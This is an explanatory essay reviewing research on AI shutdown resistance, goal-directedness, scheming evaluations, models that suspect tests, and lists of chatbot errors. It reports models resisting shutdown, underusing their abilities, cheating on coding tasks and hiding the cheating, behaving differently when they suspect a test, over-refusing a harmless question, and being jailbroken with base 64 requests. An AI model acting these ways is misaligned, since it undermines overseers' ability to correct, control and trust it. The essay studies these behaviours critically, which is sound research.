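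When Gemini did not comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that Gemini was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Their clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which resisted in any of its 500 runs. They saw the results as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, and only weak evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal.

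Their successful wording both specified which instruction took priority and told Gemini to keep requesting problems. They had added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. In those runs it was trying to comply but didn't know how, which makes the failure one of capability. Palisade's wordings, which specified the priority without explaining the procedure, were less effective when Google DeepMind tried them in its own version of the test.

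### Survival, or finishing the job

Palisade's and Google DeepMind's tests provide only weak evidence for a survival drive. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown substantially more often when told they would "never run again", but warned that they had probably recognised the threat as fiction because it was so unrealistic. In Google DeepMind's test, threatening to wipe the model had no effect once the instructions made clear what took priority.

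A commenter on Palisade's post suggested instead that the models may act as if a program were about to grade them, because developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can mark automatically. The commenter rewrote the instructions to say that a model would earn points for the problems, but for the shutdown instead if it received a shutdown notice. With these instructions, o3 and o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs each, and codex-mini resisted in one. When the commenter added a warning that the model would never run again, no model resisted in more than two of 100 runs. The commenter had adjusted the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini, but not o3.

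This explanation falls between confusion and a wish to survive. A model could understand an instruction and still give it less weight than finishing the problems, because training had rewarded finishing them. That would be a goal failure, even if the goal was only to complete a list of sums.

If a model complies once its instructions are clearer, it may still have been pursuing the wrong goal. An employee who takes printer paper home and stops when the manager forbids it may not have known the rule, or may have known it and wanted the paper less than the manager's approval. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made the same argument about the models. On this view, they had recognised that shutdown would prevent them from finishing their task, which is the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but an explicit order outweighed it. Developers can't write an explicit order against every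 harmful act that might help with some task.

One of the post's authors distinguished two versions of that prediction. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task. In the general version, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The author thought the narrow version, together with ordinary obedience to instructions, explained all the results, though this didn't rule out the general version. The commenter saw no real gap between the two, since a model would only have to notice that the same reasoning applies to more tasks. They agreed about what had happened in the test but disagreed about what stronger models will do. The test provides little evidence on that question, because nobody gave the models a long-term goal that shutdown would obstruct.

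*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail a later, larger study by the Palisade researchers, which covered 13 models. With no instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted it in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When users told them to comply, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and in 2 percent when told that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else.

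Thorstad reads most of these results as evidence against widespread resistance, because the problem lay largely with one model, in one kind of task, where resisting did no significant harm. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent one-week student project, supports the claim that wording affects resistance. It found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs with one of Palisade's wordings and in none with Google DeepMind's.

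Unclear instructions are therefore enough to explain the behaviour of most of the models. They explain Grok 4's behaviour poorly, because it still resisted in two thirds of runs under wording that already addressed the conflict. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so explaining the correct procedure might still have helped. An overlearned habit of finishing tasks fits Grok 4's results at least as well, without assuming that the model fears being switched off.

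### Ability that a model does not use

The shutdown tests ask whether a model obeys. A quieter failure occurs when it accepts the task and does it less well than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

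A score of 1 means that the model applied everything it could do, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In the simplest of their four tasks, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block would typically be off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of nine readings by less than 0.3.

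To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of only reporting the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers was the height the model should have reached.

Suppose models build a tower from two of four blocks, and choosing the blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. One model measures well enough to reach 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. It gains 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice, so its score is about 0.67. A second model measures badly and could reach only 16.2 centimetres, which it does, so its score is 1. An ordinary test would rate the two models the same because their towers are equally high. But the second lacks skill, while the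 first has skill it didn't use, so training the first to measure better would help little.

The other tasks required more thought and more steps. In one, models had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

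Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a longer task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the longer task but still scored close to 1, because they made about as many mistakes when building was the whole task.

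The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain why they measured less. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model.

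The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, its score will be too high. The method also assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together, because poor planning could otherwise be mistaken for low effort. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in three tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. All eight models tested are now old, and every task involved blocks.

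A low score doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. In that case the failure would have a goal behind it, though a very ordinary one. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that grew out of the work on R1 and Kimi, similarly found that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a general disposition towards less effort. The paper found no signs that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but flaws in the tests limited confidence in that result. Redwood Research describes models that invent excuses for stopping early, which raise the same question.

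*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate ability from propensity more systematically. It first gives an agent standard tests of ability, then alters its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the activity of the agent's neural network, which might reveal a wrong belief about the surroundings even if the behaviour was ambiguous.

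*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities as mathematically different from abilities, because more ability generally makes success more likely, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an assistant can ask its user too few clarifying questions and make avoidable mistakes, or ask so many that it is useless. The paper therefore gives each task an "ideal band" and treats success as likely when the model's propensity falls inside it. In tests on six families of models, propensities measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensity with ability gave better predictions than using either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test questions for more propensities, each marked with the lower and upper limits of its band.

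### Lessons from ape language

The main criticism of this field concerns its standards of evidence. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. In one exciting early report, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, signed with its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and begged for an orange.

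Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in language that implies beliefs and desires. For instance, one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. In another study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that it did so, which is hard to distinguish from following instructions.

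They also argue that a frightening scenario can make an unremarkable result seem important. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. In the shutdown dispute, the control that removed the conflict is the kind of comparison they were asking for.

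Their demand for controls does not apply equally to all research on bad behaviour. A single transcript of blackmail, however contrived the situation, would refute a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone. Controls become essential when somebody infers from the transcript how often the model would do this elsewhere, or why. Mayne makes a similar distinction in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*. Showing that a model can do something harmful is enough to put the danger on a list, but deciding how much money and effort it deserves requires an estimate of the model's propensity to do it. If researchers mistake obedience for malice in a test, the result will draw resources away from other problems. Mayne accepts that alarming demonstrations probably bring in more resources than they misdirect, but thinks they damage the field's credibility in the long run.

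The complaint about language is weaker. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without revealing anything about their own desires. But a company that deploys a model as an assistant needs to know how the assistant character behaves, even if that behavior reveals nothing about the model's own desires. Testing for deception also requires asking what the system believes, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge when they define deception as misleading someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts.

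They anticipated the objection that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They replied that the ability alone is a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is true when the operator means well, but it leaves out misuse.

The most substantial response came from the same institute. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models opportunities to do things their users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They independently varied 12 features of 11 situations and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and the humans'. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler and plain instructions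 not to misbehave.

To avoid what they call circular analysis, the researchers adjusted their stories on random combinations of features and models. If they had instead adjusted a story about a threatened AI until a model misbehaved, and then removed the threat, misbehaviour would probably have declined somewhat whether or not the threat had caused it. Any change would be likely to have that effect, because they would have selected the first version for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour.

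Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour, with the strategic share between 30 and 70 percent for most models. Where stated goals and goal conflicts had a large effect, they increased misbehaviour in 92 percent of cases, which is hard to explain by the quirks of one story. But whether the forbidden act would achieve anything made little difference, although this should strongly affect a system that calculates consequences. The researchers caution that they may have signalled this feature too subtly.

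Even a large effect of goal conflict does not necessarily mean that a model has the wrong goal. Recent Claude models reacted most strongly to goal conflict, and much of the effect came from a scenario in which a user wanted an urgent email sent. When there was a conflict, the models often asked for clarification before sending it. The study counted this as misbehaviour, but a careful assistant might do the same. UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, concludes that earlier demonstrations were partly signs of "genuine misalignment". The paper describes its evidence on that question as indirect, and this more cautious reading seems better.

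### Models that expect a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs. When Gemini was instructed in advance to comply, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the figure among them was 89 percent. Gemini may have treated getting round the shutdown as the solution to a puzzle. Suspecting a test can also make a model less likely to try to preserve itself. The Palisade researchers cite an Anthropic study in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real.

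Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour, since only the second can game the result. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and it warned the investors about equally often in those runs as in the others. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model that can pick out tests from a set of transcripts may not recognise when it is being tested itself.

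Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could consistently read, the Claude 4.5 models were the most likely to mention that they might be in a test, and they did so at high rates in many of the situations. Such suspicion weakens reassuring results as well as alarming ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage when four models, two from the Claude 4.5 family, worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. This result is less reassuring if the models suspected a test, since they might behave differently elsewhere.

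More realistic tests should arouse less suspicion, but it is unclear what makes models suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that even an explicit conflict between a model's goals and those of its users at most doubled the odds that Claude 4.5 models would mention a test. As suspicion becomes more common, it also becomes harder to compare suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones, as Aditya and Gerson did, because fewer unsuspicious runs are left. A model may also suspect a test in some of the remaining runs without writing it down.

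## What lists of chatbot errors show about dangerous AI

Most public evidence of chatbot errors comes from people who ask a question, get a silly answer and post a screenshot, whereas a controlled test of a model's motives can take hundreds of thousands of runs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so many people posted these screenshots that researchers began compiling lists of the errors. The lists can seem to support three different conclusions: that AI systems are too incompetent to be dangerous, that their errors are unrelated to the danger, or that the errors show how little control developers have over what they build.

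### Two collections from early 2023

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis opened a public corpus of language-model errors in January 2023 and explained why in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* (2023). A chatbot's answers vary at random, so one example proves little. A correct answer may only reflect similar text in the training data, which outsiders could not inspect. No research group can think of every question worth asking, and Marcus and Davis themselves had tested language models for about three years without checking whether they could count.

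Nearly a hundred entries arrived in the first five days. Davis submitted an exchange in which another user asked ChatGPT whether any prime numbers differ by exactly 3. Only 2 and 5 do, but ChatGPT also listed 3 and 6, 5 and 8, and several others, then offered a proof that there are infinitely many such pairs. Another entry records seven references that a version of GPT-3 invented. Marcus contributed a question about the gender of the first US president, which ChatGPT declined to answer, apparently to avoid seeming biased. On other attempts, ChatGPT sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

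Marcus and Davis thought such mistakes were inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another. They let readers judge how well ChatGPT understood the world and how far to trust it. They also acknowledged that the corpus had rough categories, some unconvincing examples and no successes, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

A month later, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorted examples, mostly from Twitter, into eleven categories: reasoning, logic, arithmetic, factual errors, bias, humour, coding, grammar and spelling, self-awareness, ethics, and everything else. In one example, a man's sister was half his age when he was 6, and ChatGPT gave her age when he is 70 as 73 instead of 67. In another, it answered that 103 is not prime because 3 and 101 divide it. A few entries are errors only on one reading of the question. For example,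 ChatGPT answered that if someone shoots one of five birds on a branch, four remain, and Borji marked this wrong because the others would fly away.

Borji wanted a reference point for measuring later chatbots. He concluded that ChatGPT needed to improve at reasoning and mathematics and to show less bias. He considered it uncertain whether existing technology could fix these faults. Neither collection contains any conclusion about an AI catastrophe.

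### The same kinds of question in 2026

Some entries were out of date within weeks. An early version of ChatGPT could not tell what was too small in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small." Borji found that the January 30, 2023 version answered correctly. The early version had also written a program that used race and gender to rate how good a scientist someone was, favouring white men. The later version replied that neither affects how good a scientist someone is.

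Larger improvements followed. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists an October 2024 retest in which he gave OpenAI's o1-preview mathematics and science problems he had tried on GPT-4 the year before. A reader's comment on Marcus's newsletter quotes Davis's conclusion that the new model was "very much stronger". In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers gave newer models requests from logged conversations with older chatbots. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, though most of the remaining failures were of a kind that goes unnoticed in the conversation.

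Models have also caught up with people on trick questions. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions that ordinary people find easy, people averaged 83.7 percent, and the best model in mid-2026, Claude Fable, scored 81.9 percent. By September, Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5, according to Tabbit, a website that reports such scores. The human average comes from only nine people, so the models' lead is uncertain.

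Other old errors have persisted. Several entries in the 2023 corpus show ChatGPT failing to count the letters in a word. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three. ChatGPT told one user that it has one, and answered two in TechRadar's own test. The task is harder for language models than it looks because they convert words into numbers that represent meaning better than spelling. In September, Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026) reported on a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode, running an older model, miscounted the e's in a word and insisted that it was right.

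The cranberry error resembles one that Borji noticed three years earlier. ChatGPT correctly answered that a father with four daughters, each of whom has a brother, has five children. When Borji changed the puzzle to four sons, each of whom has a sister, it wrongly answered eight. A model that passes a well-known test item may have learned only that item, so new variations are a better check than the original lists.

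In one newer puzzle, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but many models recommend walking. In a May 2026 test, chorrocks counted 21 outright failures in 51 runs across a range of models (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). Even in December 2026, the leading model scored 92.4 percent on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that models get right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). So the average answer is much better than in 2023, but the best models still make some mistakes that few people would.

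### Too incompetent to be dangerous

One might take these mistakes as evidence that AI cannot yet do much damage. Set out in full, the reasoning needs a step that is easy to leave unstated:

1. A system needs a high level of general competence to cause a catastrophe.
2. Chatbots fail at tasks that almost any adult can do.
3. A system that fails at easy tasks will also fail at the harder ones that a catastrophe would require.
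4. Chatbots are therefore too incompetent to cause a catastrophe.

A contributor to the 2023 corpus came close to stating step 3 by asking how a system that fails to understand the concepts in simple situations could understand them in more complex ones. This inference is usually fair for people, since someone who cannot add, for example, will not be able to audit a company.

A language model's failure at one task does not show that it will fail at others. John August (2026), a screenwriter, spent several hours in July 2026 trying to get leading models to solve jigsaw puzzles, and found them "shockingly bad". The same generation of models was making breakthroughs on mathematical conjectures and could work alone for hours, finding security flaws in software and potentially exploiting them. The ability to break into computers is more relevant to whether an AI is dangerous than the ability to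 solve jigsaws.

AI ability is just as uneven within mathematics. *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) describes a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit, two letters may share a digit, and ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. The puzzle reduces to 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E = 20,320, and a patient schoolchild could work through the possibilities. It has seven solutions if A is not zero. The blogger found all seven by hand in February 2026, but ChatGPT missed some. Anyone who judged AI's mathematical ability by that puzzle would have badly underestimated what models could do that year.

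Unreliability might still offer some protection. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It will complete the plan in only about 37 percent of attempts. But at 99.9 percent per step, the figure rises to about 90 percent, so the protection shrinks quickly as models improve. It is also weaker if the system can correct its mistakes or try again without anyone stopping it. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a better than 99 percent chance of working at least once in 500 independent attempts.

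Marcus himself has not relied on this inference. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete (Taipei Times). He was worried about systems that people could not control very well. Step 1 is also disputable, since an unreliable system with enough access can do serious harm.

### Irrelevant because the danger assumes competence

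People who accept the classical argument can dismiss the lists for the opposite reason:

1. The classical argument is about systems far more capable than the chatbots in the lists.
2. The recorded errors come from a lack of capability.
3. Systems capable enough to be dangerous will not make these errors.
4. The errors therefore tell us nothing about what a dangerous system would do.

The improvements since 2023 support step 3 for many of the entries. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a further reason not to be reassured by a falling error rate. They consider a system that plans its actions using two separately learned models. The transition model, *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>), predicts the next situation from the present one and the action taken. The reward model, *p*(*r*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>),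 estimates how good each situation is. The system uses the transition model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead, then carries out the sequence that the reward model scores highest.

If the transition model is poor, the system's plans go wrong in unfamiliar situations, and better predictions would probably help. But if the reward model is biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

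Suppose a manufacturer uses a system like this to keep its customers satisfied, but the reward model has learned to measure satisfaction by the number of logged complaints. Repairing a common fault would prevent 60 complaints a week. The system could instead redesign the complaints page so that fewer people finish the form. At first it understands customers so poorly that its best redesign would stop only 30 complaints a week, so it repairs the fault. It also sends some refunds to the wrong accounts.

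The manufacturer then improves the transition model. Refunds now reach the right accounts, and the system can design a page that stops 90 complaints a week, so it no longer does repairs. A list of its errors would get shorter while customers became worse off.

A more accurate model of the world, including what customers want, would not necessarily solve the problem, because this system already predicts that customers will be annoyed. Its reward model gives that prediction no weight unless the annoyance leads to a logged complaint.

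Ngo and colleagues say only that improving the transition model "could" increase goal failures if the reward model is systematically biased. They use planning systems with two separate parts to build intuition. A chatbot is usually a single network, and they leave open how far such networks plan towards goals they represent internally. Their argument therefore explains why fewer errors would not show that a system is safe, but it does not show that any particular chatbot has a wrong goal.

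Step 2 is the weak point, because not every error on the lists comes from a lack of skill. ChatGPT could identify the first president's gender, since on some attempts it did. On others it apparently held back because OpenAI had trained it to avoid offence. The inference holds for the errors about the sister's age and the number 103, but not for errors like this one.

### A warning about control

Marcus drew a different lesson in March 2023. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus called language models a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control, and wrote that control was the real issue. An essay published in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, had already made a fuller version of the case:

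1. OpenAI worked hard, with the best methods available, to stop ChatGPT from doing certain things.
2. ChatGPT did them anyway.
3. AI companies have no better method in reserve for stronger systems.
4. A failure that is only embarrassing in a chatbot could be disastrous in a much stronger system.
5. Unless the methods improve, companies will be unable to prevent such disasters.

The essay's examples came from users who had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions. ChatGPT would explain how to start a car without the key if the request was written in base 64, a code that represents data as ordinary characters. The essayist also cited an experiment in which Redwood Research tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Halving the failure rate took about 6,000 examples of bad output. If every further 6,000 halved it again, which was only a guess, 60,000 examples would cut the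 original rate to about a thousandth, but it would never reach zero.

The essayist expected OpenAI to fix its public-relations problem. Within months or years, perhaps only spies and a few obsessives could break the restrictions, which is about the standard of ordinary computer security. That might be good enough for the next few products, but it would not be enough for a system whose first failure was a disaster, or for one that behaved well only while being watched.

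*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case with examples up to 2026. It reports that users can still get every AI to ignore its restrictions, and often find out how within hours of a model's release. To support step 3, it quotes a 2023 statement by two leaders of OpenAI's safety research that nobody had a way to steer a superintelligent AI.

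Whether chatbot errors are evidence that stronger AI will be dangerous depends on which errors one counts. A wrong sum is, in a loose sense, a failure of control, because developers want correct sums and don't always get them. But greater skill fixes such errors, so there is no reason to expect them to matter more in stronger systems.

Cases where ChatGPT gives forbidden answers are more informative. When it refuses a plain request but grants a disguised one, it is clearly able to refuse. It may have failed to recognise the disguise, a lack of skill that a stronger model might not share. The base 64 example is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT understood the coded request well enough to answer it. Its ability to answer carried over to an unfamiliar kind of text, but its tendency to refuse did not. Researchers look for this pattern in goal misgeneralization, though here it may only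 reflect a gap in the training.

Borji's archive has a much weaker example. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hotwire a car, so Borji asked it to help two people with a paper on the subject. He wrote that this got around the safeguards. ChatGPT replied that the method was outdated and suggested research into electronic hacking and key cloning as a way to prevent theft. It gave no instructions for any of this, so it is doubtful that the safeguards failed.

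When a user tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, the chatbot is following the user's instructions instead of its developer's. This shows that the developer's restrictions are unreliable, which matters a great deal for misuse, but it does not show that the system has an aim of its own.

Restrictions can also be too strict. OpenAI quickly patched the bias that users had exposed, but Marcus and Davis found the new guardrails too loose in some places and absurdly cautious in others. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to avoid prejudice, but the system was sometimes so cautious that it refused to discuss an obvious fact, such as the first president's gender.

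### Errors that a model has already noticed

Errors are most useful for judging control when the model demonstrably had the right answer and nobody was trying to trick it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a test that can identify such errors. Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other differed in a single figure or assumption that made it physically impossible. The instructions didn't warn the models that some problems were impossible, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

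One impossible problem concerns a loaded beam on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The other figures imply that the beam's left end rises by 3.49 millimetres, but the problem states that a gauge shows it sinking by 2.84. Three Claude models all marked this as solved:

- Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the gauge reading.
- Sonnet 5 considered whether the end had lifted and took the false reading as proof that it had not.
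- Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the rest of the problem, set it aside and solved the corrected version.

An error list would contain the same entry three times. Lack of skill explains the other two results but not Fable 5.1's, because only Fable 5.1 had found the flaw.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 each received 30 impossible problems, and in 12 of the 90 replies they gave an answer when they should have rejected the problem. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version of the problem. The same models solved nearly all the valid problems. Answering the impossible ones could still have consequences, because a program that read only the status of each reply would pass the result to an engineer as a solution.

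This does not show that the models meant to mislead anyone. They told the reader about the flaw, and "cannot solve" is an odd label for a problem they had just corrected and solved. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing that label with "flawed" and asking for an explanation of the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, so the original answer options caused part of the failure. But three also solved fewer of the valid problems.

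MIRI gives a case that is harder to blame on wording. A user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places where it was harder to spot. Ngo and colleagues had predicted something similar in training, where developers who penalise only the misbehaviour they catch may teach a system which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. A conversation does not retrain a model, so the case does not confirm the prediction, but it does show why fewer visible errors could mean either less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to spot.

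Like the 2023 collections, MIRI's memo is a selection of failures, and it doesn't give a frequency for most of them. Some also have more ordinary explanations than a hidden aim. For example, before Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok went far beyond that instruction, but the instruction probably helped cause the behaviour.

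There is also evidence that control can improve. Haiku 4.5 rejected 2 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 7, while the newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30. General skill does not fully account for this, because GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of the 25 separate valid problems, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8, but rejected 28 of the impossible ones. Models can therefore get better at declining bad requests as well as answering good ones. However, researchers have an answer key for mechanics problems, and when they have to judge behaviour without one, they cannot as easily tell improvement from better concealment.

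### What an error must show

A recorded error is direct evidence for the classical argument only if the system could have done what its developers or users intended, an unclear request does not explain the failure, and the system's behavior served some other goal that it also pursues when circumstances change.

The ability condition, which comes from the work on goal misgeneralization, excludes most arithmetic errors, and the clarity condition excludes the birds-on-the-branch example. An error that meets both conditions but serves no consistent goal, such as an intermittent refusal, is evidence of weak control. This is indirectly relevant to the classical argument, because developers who cannot reliably correct small faults in a chatbot's behavior may not be able to correct a wrong goal either.

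| Recorded error | Could the system have done better? | Does it serve another end? | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's age given as 73 | Not shown | No | Missing skill |
| Refusal to give the first president's gender | Yes, it answered correctly on other attempts | Not consistently | Weak control |
| Car-theft advice given in base 64 | Yes, it refused the plain request | The user's | Weak control, risk of misuse |
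| Impossible beam marked "solved" by Fable 5.1 | Yes, it stated the flaw | Not shown | Weak control, partly unclear options |
| Repeated cheating on programming tasks | Yes, it could have admitted failure | Possibly, appearing to succeed | A possible wrong goal |

The cheating case comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but the only evidence for it is one user's account. Someone would have to repeat it with other tasks and clear instructions to find out whether the model consistently produced the appearance of success instead of an honest report.

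Few entries in the 2023 corpus can be sorted this confidently. The submission form required the name of the model, a description of the error, and a screenshot or the text. Contributors were not asked to rerun the question, reword it or try an easier version. The question about the first president is informative only because other people had also asked it, and some of them got the right answer.

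## The argument that mediocre systems with power are the main hazard

In March 2023, Marcus argued that people of ordinary intelligence have caused trouble throughout history, often because they had power. He thought power usually came down to access, and wrote, "In principle, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world." He applied the same reasoning to AI and coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI. This included systems such as GPT-4, which were unreliable but had a great many users and growing access to the outside world. Adept.AI, for example, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software.

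Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The harm a system can do depends more on its power, which usually means its access, than on its intelligence.
2. Companies are giving unreliable systems wide access.
3. Unreliable systems fail in ways that nobody foresees.
4. Serious harm from AI therefore does not have to wait for superintelligence.

Marcus says least about step 3, but other writers give examples. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

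The nuclear codes example shows that someone with enough access needs very little intelligence to do enormous harm, but it doesn't show that access is independent of intelligence. The fool in the example already has the codes, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom were worried about systems clever enough to acquire resources that nobody had given them. Step 1 is therefore most convincing when people decide what a system can access and the system does nothing to change that.

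Marcus argued that mediocre AI is a serious hazard but left open whether it is the main one. He was speaking of the near term, and he doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. But he also signed an open letter about advanced AI and agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to worry about more distant dangers. "It's not an either/or situation," he wrote. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked him to rank AI against other threats, Marcus called the ranking a red herring. He pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but doctors should still work on it. He had no idea how likely the worst outcomes were, and said that a figure of 1 percent he had posted was only a thought experiment.

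### Who makes the stronger claim

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, came closer to making this argument. UW CSE (2015), his department's news page, quotes him as saying that the problem with machines at that stage was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". According to the same page, he and a colleague thought much more general AI would need safeguards but believed such AI was a long way off.

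The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the claim outright in a 2018 newspaper article, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019). She wrote that the most dangerous aspect of AI systems is that "we will trust them too much ..." without fully knowing their limits. Her evidence was a series of mistakes no person would make. For instance, programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed when someone changed the background colour or moved the paddle. Her comparison of this danger with superintelligence also depended on her certainty that predictions of human-level AI by the mid-2020s would fail, because the further off such systems are, the more the present ones matter by comparison.

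Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI too readily believe its promoters. They said that many products don't work, and that people should ask whether a product works before asking whether it has the right values. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they identified 283 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. In one, Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One man it flagged had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

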